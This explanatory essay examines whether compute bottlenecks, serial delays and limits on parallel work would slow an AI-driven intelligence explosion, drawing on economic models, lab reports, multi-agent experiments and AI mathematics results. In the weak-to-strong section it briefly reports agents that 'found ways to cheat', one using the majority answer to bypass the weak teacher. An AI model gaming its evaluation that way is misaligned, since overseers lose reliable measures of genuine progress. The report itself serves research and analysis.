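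Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed each company chose the cheapest mix of chips and people for its research. The price of computing fell sharply relative to wages in those years, and the companies used far more computing per employee. This gave an estimate of 2.58, which means labour can readily replace computing.

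Their second version measures the computing input by the number of experiments near the scale of the largest training run, rather than by the total amount of computing. As the largest runs grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. These experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, because the runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. The estimate of σ was now −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

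The two versions differ in whether the serial part of the job grows. In the first, an experiment needs the same amount of computing however large the leading models become. In the second, useful experiments get larger as those models do, so a company needs more and more chips just to run as many experiments as before.

The data can't settle which estimate is right. They cover only 27 company-years and include no direct figures for research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed it was one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption is especially damaging to the second estimate, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. The estimate then depends entirely on how staff numbers moved with prices, and those numbers include people who do no research.

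AI systems that do research also need chips to run on. Whitfill and Wu assume the supply of these chips is fixed, so the number of AI researchers grows only as better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise separates the computing power that runs AI researchers from the computing power for their experiments. It also lists human labour, data and computing power for training as possible bottlenecks, so after one is removed, another may limit progress.

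### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question from the other direction, by asking how much slower research would be with less labour. They imagine three companies, each with the same total amount of computing, in units of one H100 (a widely used AI chip) running for a year:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
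|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Typical of a leading AI company | A mixture, including some of the best | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| Time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. In a calendar year, each does as much thinking as a person would in 50 years, but the chips run no faster, so they are 50 times slower relative to the researchers' thinking.

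Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large, so he expects it to speed up research by at least 10 times, and probably about 20. He argues that anyone who thinks computing is the real bottleneck should explain why SlowCorp would do so badly with the same amount of computing.

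In the formula for research effort, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, cutting labour to a fiftieth makes research 25 times slower, but raising it 50-fold only makes research twice as fast. The two changes alter the speed of research by the same factor only if σ is 1. If computing is a bottleneck, we should therefore expect a large loss from having fewer researchers, and that loss doesn't imply a large gain from having more.

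Greenblatt answers that nothing obvious makes the present balance special. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly than people could use the same reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that human speed would only double their progress. Companies choose how much to spend on chips and staff, which should arguably keep the two roughly in balance, but he doubts that this matters much because research computing has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without becoming useless for lack of people.

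A commenter objected that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest runs had not grown in the same way, which is the idea behind Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. One reply was that a company could aim for a final training run about 1,000 times smaller and have enough compute for many experiments near that scale. According to the reply, this would set the company back by a little over four years of progress in methods, which fast AI researchers might soon make up.

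Other objections concern SlowCorp itself. It couldn't finish an ordinary training run in a week, because spreading the run over 50 times as many chips doesn't make it 50 times as fast. Readers are asked to ignore this and imagine faster chips instead. SlowCorp would also be using methods developed by others for a world with more labour. A company that had always been short of researchers would have automated more of its routine experiments and might do considerably better. SlowCorp's poor performance would then be partly due to the sudden change, and the gain from the opposite change would be smaller than Greenblatt's guess.

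### A budget instead of a number of workers

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models any field of research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. Progress depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much of a bottleneck the remaining tasks are. In his main example, progress is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs (σ = 0.5), as in Amdahl's law.

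His ceilings are nevertheless higher than Amdahl's, because he holds the research budget fixed and lets the laboratory decide how to spend it. Suppose machines account for a third of spending and become infinitely productive. Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of 1.5 for removing a third of the work. But the laboratory can also move the money it saves on machines to human work, which gives it 1.5 times as much human work as before. The total speedup is 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25.

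AI that takes over human tasks as well raises the ceiling much further:

| Share of present human tasks that infinitely productive AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 80% | 56 |
| 90% | 225 |

A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over more than half of the human tasks. If it takes over 80%, it needs to be only about ten times as productive as present machines. In this model, doing more kinds of task therefore matters more than doing the same ones better. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its model of AI research, where better technology both gets more work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. That model doesn't include any shortage of computing for experiments.

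That shortage would lower the ceilings. If experiments take half of a laboratory's research budget and AI does everything else instantly and at no cost, Jones's formula allows a speedup of 4. A factor of 2 in that speedup comes from spending the savings on twice as many experiments. If each experiment depends on the result of the last, the extra ones can't run in parallel, and the speedup is only 2.

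Jones supports his choice of the harmonic mean with a 2019 study in which he and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated the strength of bottlenecks in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The median estimate was close to the harmonic mean, but the study measured the effect of varying the people on a team, not the machines. He also argues from experience that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This shows that one very fast tool isn't enough, but an AI that does most of the tasks would be different, as his own table suggests.

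### What the laboratories report

According to the laboratories' own figures, AI is doing more of the research work, mostly with people in charge. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research became. If the work Claude led had taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, though Claude presumably also speeds up work that it doesn't lead.

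In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that take a few days, under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to intervene.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an outside study by Kirgis and colleagues, suggests why. They gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they fit the pattern in which agents become fast at coding before their judgement becomes reliable.

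### Measuring research taste

The replies to Newman relied heavily on AI systems becoming better than people at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this directly on eight research tasks, such as selecting training data and adjusting existing models. The AI system being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results. A second AI system, the same in every run, writes the code, so the tested system can't raise its score by being better at coding. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing on one H100, and the experiments run one at a time.

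At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best attempt became the baseline. A system that needs half as much compute as the baseline to reach the same score has a *compute multiplier* of 2. The best system, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In the 100-hour project, a multiplier of 2.3 would cut the 10 hours of experiments to 4.3 hours. If AI also did all the other stages, the speedup would rise from 8.5 to about 16.

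The compute multiplier of the leading systems has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. AI systems' speed at matching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it. The first trend matters for research that people could have done anyway, but the second matters more to a laboratory that wants results beyond the reach of its experts.

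The study also has some evidence that more thinking can replace computing, since Claude Opus 5.0 needed less computing when it had a larger budget for reasoning. In one version, it had to keep working between experiments until it had either written 200,000 tokens or received the next result. It made numerical predictions and decided in advance when to stop an experiment that was going badly. This version's multiplier was 1.38 times that of the ordinary version at the same reasoning setting, and it cost 53% more, but the difference in multipliers could be due to chance.

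The systems still wasted experiments. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, so it seldom abandoned an idea halfway through.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. There were also none among about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, or among the human experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods. The tasks may not require new ideas, or 40 hours on one chip may be too little to develop them.

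The tasks are also easier to judge than much real research, because a quick and reliable score shows whether an idea worked. On four tasks with the scoring method hidden, the multipliers of two models fell by roughly half, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The AI systems might do better with an equal budget, however, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

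All eight tasks begin with a problem somebody else chose, so they don't test the first stage of research. They also run on one chip, so they can't test whether an AI system knows which small experiments will mislead it about a large training run. The researchers Forethought interviewed disagreed about how far small experiments could replace large ones, and a laboratory's speedup may depend more on this than on how quickly its AI can code.

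## Running very large numbers of AI researchers at once

If AI systems could do every stage of research as well as people do, including choosing the questions, a laboratory could add researchers by running more copies. A thousand times as many researchers probably wouldn't make progress a thousand times as fast, because some would duplicate others' work. Economists have had an equation for this loss since 1995, but it leaves out steps that must be done in sequence. Several papers in 2026 tried to include them.

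### The duplication penalty

The economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who modelled research budgets) proposed the equation for technology as a whole:

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology. In AI research it usually measures software efficiency, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much AI work. L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains the exponents λ and β. If λ is below 1, researchers working at the same time "step on toes", duplicating one another's work or losing time to coordination. If β is above 0, later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones.

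At λ = 0.5, progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers:

| λ | Speedup from 1,000 times as many researchers | Speedup from a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.75 | 178 | 31,600 |
| 0.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 5.6 | 32 |

These speedups apply only at first, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose β is 1 and a laboratory takes a year to double A. With 1,000 times as many researchers and λ at 0.5, the first doubling takes 12 days. By the end of the year, A is about 33 times its original level, and the next doubling again takes about a year. The extra researchers gave the laboratory four more doublings that year but didn't permanently raise the growth rate of A.

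Past growth is of little help in estimating λ separately from β. If research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, the ratio of those rates equals λ/β, and the equation determines nothing more. When both have grown at the same rate, λ and β could both be 1, or both 0.5. Having 1,000 times as many researchers would produce a 1,000-fold speedup in the first case and a 32-fold speedup in the second. Telling these cases apart would require an experiment or a sudden change in the number of researchers.

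Even the ratio λ/β is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of how fast AI algorithms have improved, ranging from 1.5-fold a year (for the first stage of training small models) to tenfold a year (for the whole process). If research effort tripled each year, roughly in line with the paper's figures for staff and chips, these estimates would put λ/β between 0.4 and 2.1.

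*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses, for illustration only, central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β from a working paper by Chan and colleagues. With λ at 1.40, 1,000 times as many researchers would make progress almost 16,000 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with any duplication of work. Li and colleagues also quote a 90% credible interval of 0.73 to 2.09 for the ratio of λ to β.

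### A ceiling at any one moment

The standard equation allows any speed of progress at any moment, given enough researchers. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Its productivity won't double in the next ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because they have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

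If 100 engineers would take a year to double the factory's productivity and λ is 0.5, the equation wrongly predicts that about 280 billion engineers could do it in ten minutes. That is more than 30 times the world's population, so the error hasn't mattered while researchers were human. A company that can copy AI researchers could get much closer to that number.

Trammell therefore adds *parallelization technology*, the tools and methods that let more researchers work usefully at once. A factory with an accurate simulator of its production line, for example, can test many changes in parallel. In his model, the effective amount of research is the smaller of the research inputs available and the inputs that current parallelization technology can absorb. If a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and its tools can absorb 10,000, a thousandfold increase in staff has the same effect as a tenfold one.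 With λ at 0.5, progress becomes about 3.2 times as fast, compared with about 32 times without this limit.

This brings back a limit like Amdahl's, but one that can rise over time. The Sandia team raised a similar limit by finding a faster way to load programs, which made many processors worth using on shorter jobs.

Trammell gives two reasons why the ceiling is finite for AI research. The first is that experiments have serial depth, since training a network takes many steps that must happen in order. More chips can run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. A laboratory could not avoid these steps by trying every possible network at once, because a model with 10 trillion one-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings, and light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a memory that held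 them all.

The second reason is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they can find a million different things to do, learn from one another's results and combine their findings. Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, in which several AI agents divide up a project, as a technology that helps with this. Improving such tools is also a research problem, with its own serial steps and duplicated work.

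He thinks parallelization technology has usually kept ahead of the number of researchers. If so, historical growth rates contain almost no information about where the ceiling is, because research has rarely reached it.

### When the researchers improve themselves

The ceiling matters most if AI researchers make AI more efficient, because the same chips can then run more AI researchers. L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

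rate of progress = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

If λ equals β, technology grows exponentially, with each doubling taking as long as the last. If λ is larger, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 2. Mathematicians call the date when they would all be complete a *finite-time singularity*, and AI forecasters call the acceleration an *intelligence explosion*.

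Trammell sets out three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the number of AI researchers grows. The ceiling doesn't matter and the standard result holds.
2. It improves more slowly than that but faster than technology as a whole. There is still an explosion, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth. Automating research may raise the growth rate once, without making it rise indefinitely.

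As a numerical example, suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, values for which the standard equation gives an explosion. Suppose also that the laboratory is already at its ceiling and that the next doubling of A takes a year.

| Each doubling of A multiplies the number of researchers who can work usefully by | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (case 1) | 84% as long | 6.3 years |
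| 1.68 (case 2) | 92% as long | 12 years |
| 1.41 (case 3) | As long | Never |

If the multiplier is below 1.41, each doubling takes longer than the last. The outcome depends on how quickly better AI makes research easier to divide, and Trammell says researchers have barely studied this.

### Copies that share everything

Several of Trammell's own points favour fast progress. New copies of an AI researcher can start with the same knowledge as the old ones and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so replacing people with AI could greatly raise the ceiling on gains from adding researchers in a single step. Copies also won't leave to found rival companies. AI researchers may also get better at their work, for example at choosing experiments, in which case a laboratory might need fewer of them.

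A drawback of sharing everything is that copies tend to have the same ideas. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers are currently less diverse than a human team of the same size. He considers this a severe limitation, but he expects developers to be able to train AI researchers to differ more than people do.

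There is still a limit to the gains from adding AI researchers, but its size is hard to estimate from experience with people, because the property that makes copies easy to coordinate also makes them likely to duplicate one another's work.

### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Trammell co-wrote, estimates whether AI already improves AI research enough that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and the amount of computing power stayed the same. It multiplies three quantities: how much algorithms improve with more research effort, how much research effort increases with AI ability, and how much AI ability increases with better algorithms. Progress would keep accelerating if the product is greater than 1.

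The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It calculates that the loop requires a one-point rise on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure since coding agents came into use is about 9%, or 60% of that threshold, and it has been rising. The calculation is rough and based partly on reports of how much AI helps engineers, which people have overestimated before. It also leaves out a slower loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more chips.

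Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Suppose training has two parts, each using half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computing, training would be only twice as efficient. The paper calls the result a growth spurt, and it follows from applying Amdahl's formula to the amount of computing used in training instead of its duration. A part may also be near a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

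*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* challenges how the standard equation counts researchers. If L is just total research labour, then enough first-year students would be equivalent to any leading researcher, and enough copies of a weak AI would be equivalent to a strong one. The paper instead models AI as taking over a growing share of research tasks, though never quite all of them, and extra copies can't make up for a task that no copy can do.

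An explosion then requires two kinds of progress, and a surplus of one can't compensate for a shortage of the other:

- If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the remaining human tasks hold research back. With AI doing 90% of the tasks, unlimited AI labour could raise research effort about 370 times under the paper's assumptions, but no further. At 99%, the limit is about 134,000 times.
- If AI only learns to do more tasks, the same chips have to cover all of them, and each task gets less computing.

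The paper calculates a return for each kind of progress, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion to follow. It estimates 3.45 for the range of tasks (with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When it drew every input at random from its range of uncertainty, an explosion followed in 49% of draws. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the result, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

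The 49% figure depends on the model's assumption that the duplication penalty is the same for a thousand researchers as for a billion. Trammell disputes that assumption, and a ceiling on the number of useful researchers would lower the figure. The model estimates λ only in combination with other parameters, so it can't be used to predict how much a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would achieve.

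### What a fixed delay does to an explosion

The feedback equation also assumes that an improvement increases the number of AI researchers the moment somebody discovers it. In practice, a developer may have to train and test a new model first, which can take months. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay, D, so that today's workforce depends on the technology of D months ago:

rate of progress now = constant × (A now)^(1 − β) × (A as it was D months ago)^λ

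They prove that any fixed delay, however short, prevents the singularity. If the delay is three months, the workforce during the first three months depends only on technology that existed before that period began. A finite workforce makes finite progress, so A is finite at the end of the period. The same argument applies to every later three-month period. Without a delay, their example reaches its singularity after about 17 months.

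Growth can still be *super-exponential*, meaning it eventually overtakes any exponential curve because its growth rate keeps rising. If λ/β is above 1, the logarithm of A grows in the long run by a factor of λ/β in each delay period. With a three-month delay and a ratio of 1.386, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. If A is at 1,000 times its starting level when this long-run pattern begins, it passes a million times that level about 6 months later, a trillion times after another 6 months, and a trillion trillion times after 6 more.

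Ord reaches a similar conclusion by treating progress as a series of cycles. He calls the time that one cycle takes the *generation time*. A simple rule shows why it matters. Start at level 2, and let each cycle add the square of the current level:

| Cycles completed | Level | Years elapsed if every cycle takes 1 year | Years elapsed if each cycle takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
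| 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 42 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1,806 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 3.3 million | 4 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 11 trillion | 5 | 1.94 |
| Infinitely many | Infinite | Never | 2 |

The gains are the same in both cases, but only the shrinking cycles produce a singularity. Ord proves that adding just 1 per cycle produces a singularity if the cycles shorten quickly enough, and that no rate of gain does if the cycles can't get shorter than some minimum. He thinks it highly unlikely that cycle length could fall to zero, so he regards super-exponential growth without a singularity as the default.

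These results are weaker evidence about the real speed of progress than they may seem. As Ord notes, probably nobody who works on these models expects AI to reach infinity. A model with a singularity must stop being accurate at some point before it. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

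In Li and colleagues' long-run formula, halving the delay halves the time the logarithm takes to double, but adding chips to run researchers doesn't shorten the delay. As in Gustafson's enlarged jobs, the serial step takes the same time in every cycle while the amount of research that fits into a cycle grows. The growth would be slower if that research eventually reached Trammell's ceiling, which Li and colleagues' model doesn't include.

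The theorem also requires a delay before each improvement reaches the AI researchers. If some improvements, such as better instructions for the agents, took effect instantly, the proof wouldn't apply. Ord would answer that even those take some time to write and try out.

### Varying the number of agents

Trammell proposed a test in which researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and the same amount of time, and measure how progress changes with group size. He suggested the problem of making training more efficient in NanoGPT, a small program for training language models. Researchers could then see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of duplicated work from the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

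Nobody seems to have run the full test yet. The closest result is in *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), which compared four parallel agents with a single agent on four tasks. The four agents did better on three tasks. On one of those, an optimization contest problem, their average best score was 21% higher. The fourth task most resembles Trammell's proposal because it involved training a small language model, and there the four agents did no better than one.

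The groups also slowed down. On the contest problem, the four agents improved their score by only 1.2% over the second half of their budget. Letting agents communicate helped on some tasks but did not prevent the slowdown. A single agent may slow down too, so the slowdown may reflect the growing difficulty of the problem as well as duplicated work. A comparison of one agent with four also can't show what would happen with a thousand.

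*Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes how agents can duplicate work even when they share their notes and results. Two of four agents working on a piece of software independently chose the same next feature and noticed the overlap afterwards. One then posted a note claiming its next direction so that the others would avoid it, but such a note works only if the others read it in time. Within 13 minutes, the two agents had built two features twice, and the second versions didn't improve the best score. The notes recorded finished work adequately but didn't reliably show what another agent was about to try.

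Agents that share what they learn seem to do better when they also have specialised roles. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested AI researchers on tasks that included speeding up small programs for graphics chips. When the agents shared and had specialised roles, their programs took 1.3% to 33.9% less time to run than when they only shared, and 1.9% to 27.5% less than when they worked independently, depending on the task. Coordination methods can therefore improve a group's results, as Trammell's argument implies.

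The clearest gain from adding more agents comes from robotics. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each agent tested ideas on its own physical robot and copied successful methods from other agents. Adding more agent-robot pairs greatly reduced the time they needed to find a reliable way of controlling the robots. But each new agent came with its own robot for experiments, so a laboratory that adds AI researchers without adding chips for their experiments shouldn't expect the same gain.

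### Nine agents on an alignment problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel on how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. This AI safety problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher was a small language model that often misjudged which of two chat answers was better, and the student had about eight times as many parameters.

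The score was the share of the gap that a method closed, from 0 for a student no better than its teacher to 1 for a student as good as one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, they cost about $18,000, including the training runs.

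The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since they worked more hours and could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked. They also found ways to cheat. On a set of mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so it did not need the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues used the chat data for the main test because it was harder to exploit.

They also ran the nine agents with and without assigned research directions. When each agent started with a different direction, the group improved faster and finished with a higher score. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the student train on its own answers. This is direct evidence for Trammell's point about copies that think alike. It also suggests that assigning different directions is an easy remedy, at least for nine agents, though somebody would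 have to think of many more directions for a thousand.

Wen and colleagues write that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. Their experiment doesn't test this, because both groups had nine agents. Their figures also suggest a limit. If 1,000 agents had shared the 800 hours, each would have worked for 48 minutes. A training run took up to two hours, so some agents might not have finished one, and none could have learned from a series of them.

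The methods transferred unevenly to other problems. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' most successful methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they set up the test badly, and say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

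This affects how many agents a laboratory can use. The nine agents could work quickly and in parallel because the models were small and each attempt was scored soon afterward. If a method has to be tested on a full-sized model, every round includes a longer experiment that adding more agents can't shorten. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) raises the related possibility that AI developers may struggle to evaluate one set of changes before those changes enable the next.

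The same paper also considers spreading large numbers of agents across whole fields of research instead of concentrating them on one problem. A developer could spend several million dollars on each of a hundred fields before releasing a new model. Groups in different fields would rarely repeat one another's work, so this is more like running many separate jobs than dividing up one very large job. The paper predicts that developers will start with the most suitable fields, including pure mathematics, which is suitable because a computer can check a formal proof.

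## Mathematics and drug development

The claim that extra research capacity lets researchers take on new problems is most plausible for pure mathematics and least plausible for drug development. A mathematician can work on one open problem without waiting for others to be solved, and needs no physical experiment. A new drug has to pass a series of tests, several of them on people, and each test usually starts only after the previous one has succeeded.

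### The Erdős trial

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left hundreds of unsolved mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them on a website, listed 652 as open in August 2026. He chose 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult for a test of AI models. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the first results. Five models each had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

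In 340 attempts, the models solved two of the conjectures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved both, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. The attempts were independent, so with enough computing power they could all have run at once, and the whole test would have taken three days.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, allowing larger budgets and varying the setup. Counting every attempt, the results were:

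| Conjecture (Bloom's number) | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| Most of the others | 0 of 172 | |

All this cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as Astra's first run, and raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five. Repetition helps most with moderately difficult problems. If an attempt has a one in three chance of success, three attempts will solve the problem about 70% of the time. On the easiest conjectures, extra attempts found solutions that Epoch AI already had, and on the hardest they found none.

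Using a better model may therefore help more than running many copies of the same one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from a newer OpenAI model. However, that model worked under different conditions and didn't have to write every proof in Lean.

The Lean requirement can make a solved problem look unsolved, because a model could find a correct argument and run out of money before it finished translating it into Lean. An earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet added to Lean's library.

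### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure, but a result on the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture did not.

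If each family answered one of the problems, the model solved about 9% of them. This estimate is rough, because a family can contain several results and OpenAI chose which ones to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, repeat the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. Andrew Sutherland of MIT wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model could not solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

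OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes Sutherland's reply that people should treat this as unverified until they can run the model themselves. If it is true, the model's work divides almost perfectly into independent tasks that can run in parallel. The results then go to a much smaller number of people who can judge them.

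### Checking a proof without reading all of it

A referee checking an ordinary proof has to follow the whole argument. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, another test of AI systems, in which thirty experts refereed 39 submissions, with two or three on each. At that rate, 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 reviews, or 48 to 72 for each of the thirty experts.

Most of the checking of a Lean proof is automatic. In the Erdős trial, a program called Comparator compares the theorem in the submission with the trusted statement of the conjecture and rejects the submission if they differ. It also rejects any proof that assumes more than Lean's three standard axioms, and it runs the proof through Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones. A person only has to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem.

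A later OpenAI result, outside the October 6 release, shows how much reading this can save. On October 26, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists accepted the proof on November 10, after checking that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand it.

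Producing the Lean version adds an apparently short step to the critical path. OpenAI says its agents took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean proof.

A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that this Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. The Lean check therefore doesn't show that the paper's argument is correct. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or interesting.

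### What mathematicians have accepted so far

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main October 6 results had Lean proofs. The rest depend on human readers. The coverage also seems uneven. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. In computer science, the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known claim about which problems are hard even to solve approximately, has a Lean version.

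OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

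Humans have been much slower to confirm the proofs. The day after the release, *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) said that almost nobody had yet understood any of them, including the one for the Unique Games Conjecture. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, was more positive about the papers he had looked at and thought they cited other people's work better.

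Extra readers would help only if they knew the subject. Suppose a topic has three specialists and gains 30 papers, each taking a specialist a month to understand. The specialists can divide the papers and finish in ten months, but a thousand mathematicians from other fields would first have to learn the topic. A Lean proof lets people use a result before then, although they may not learn much from it.

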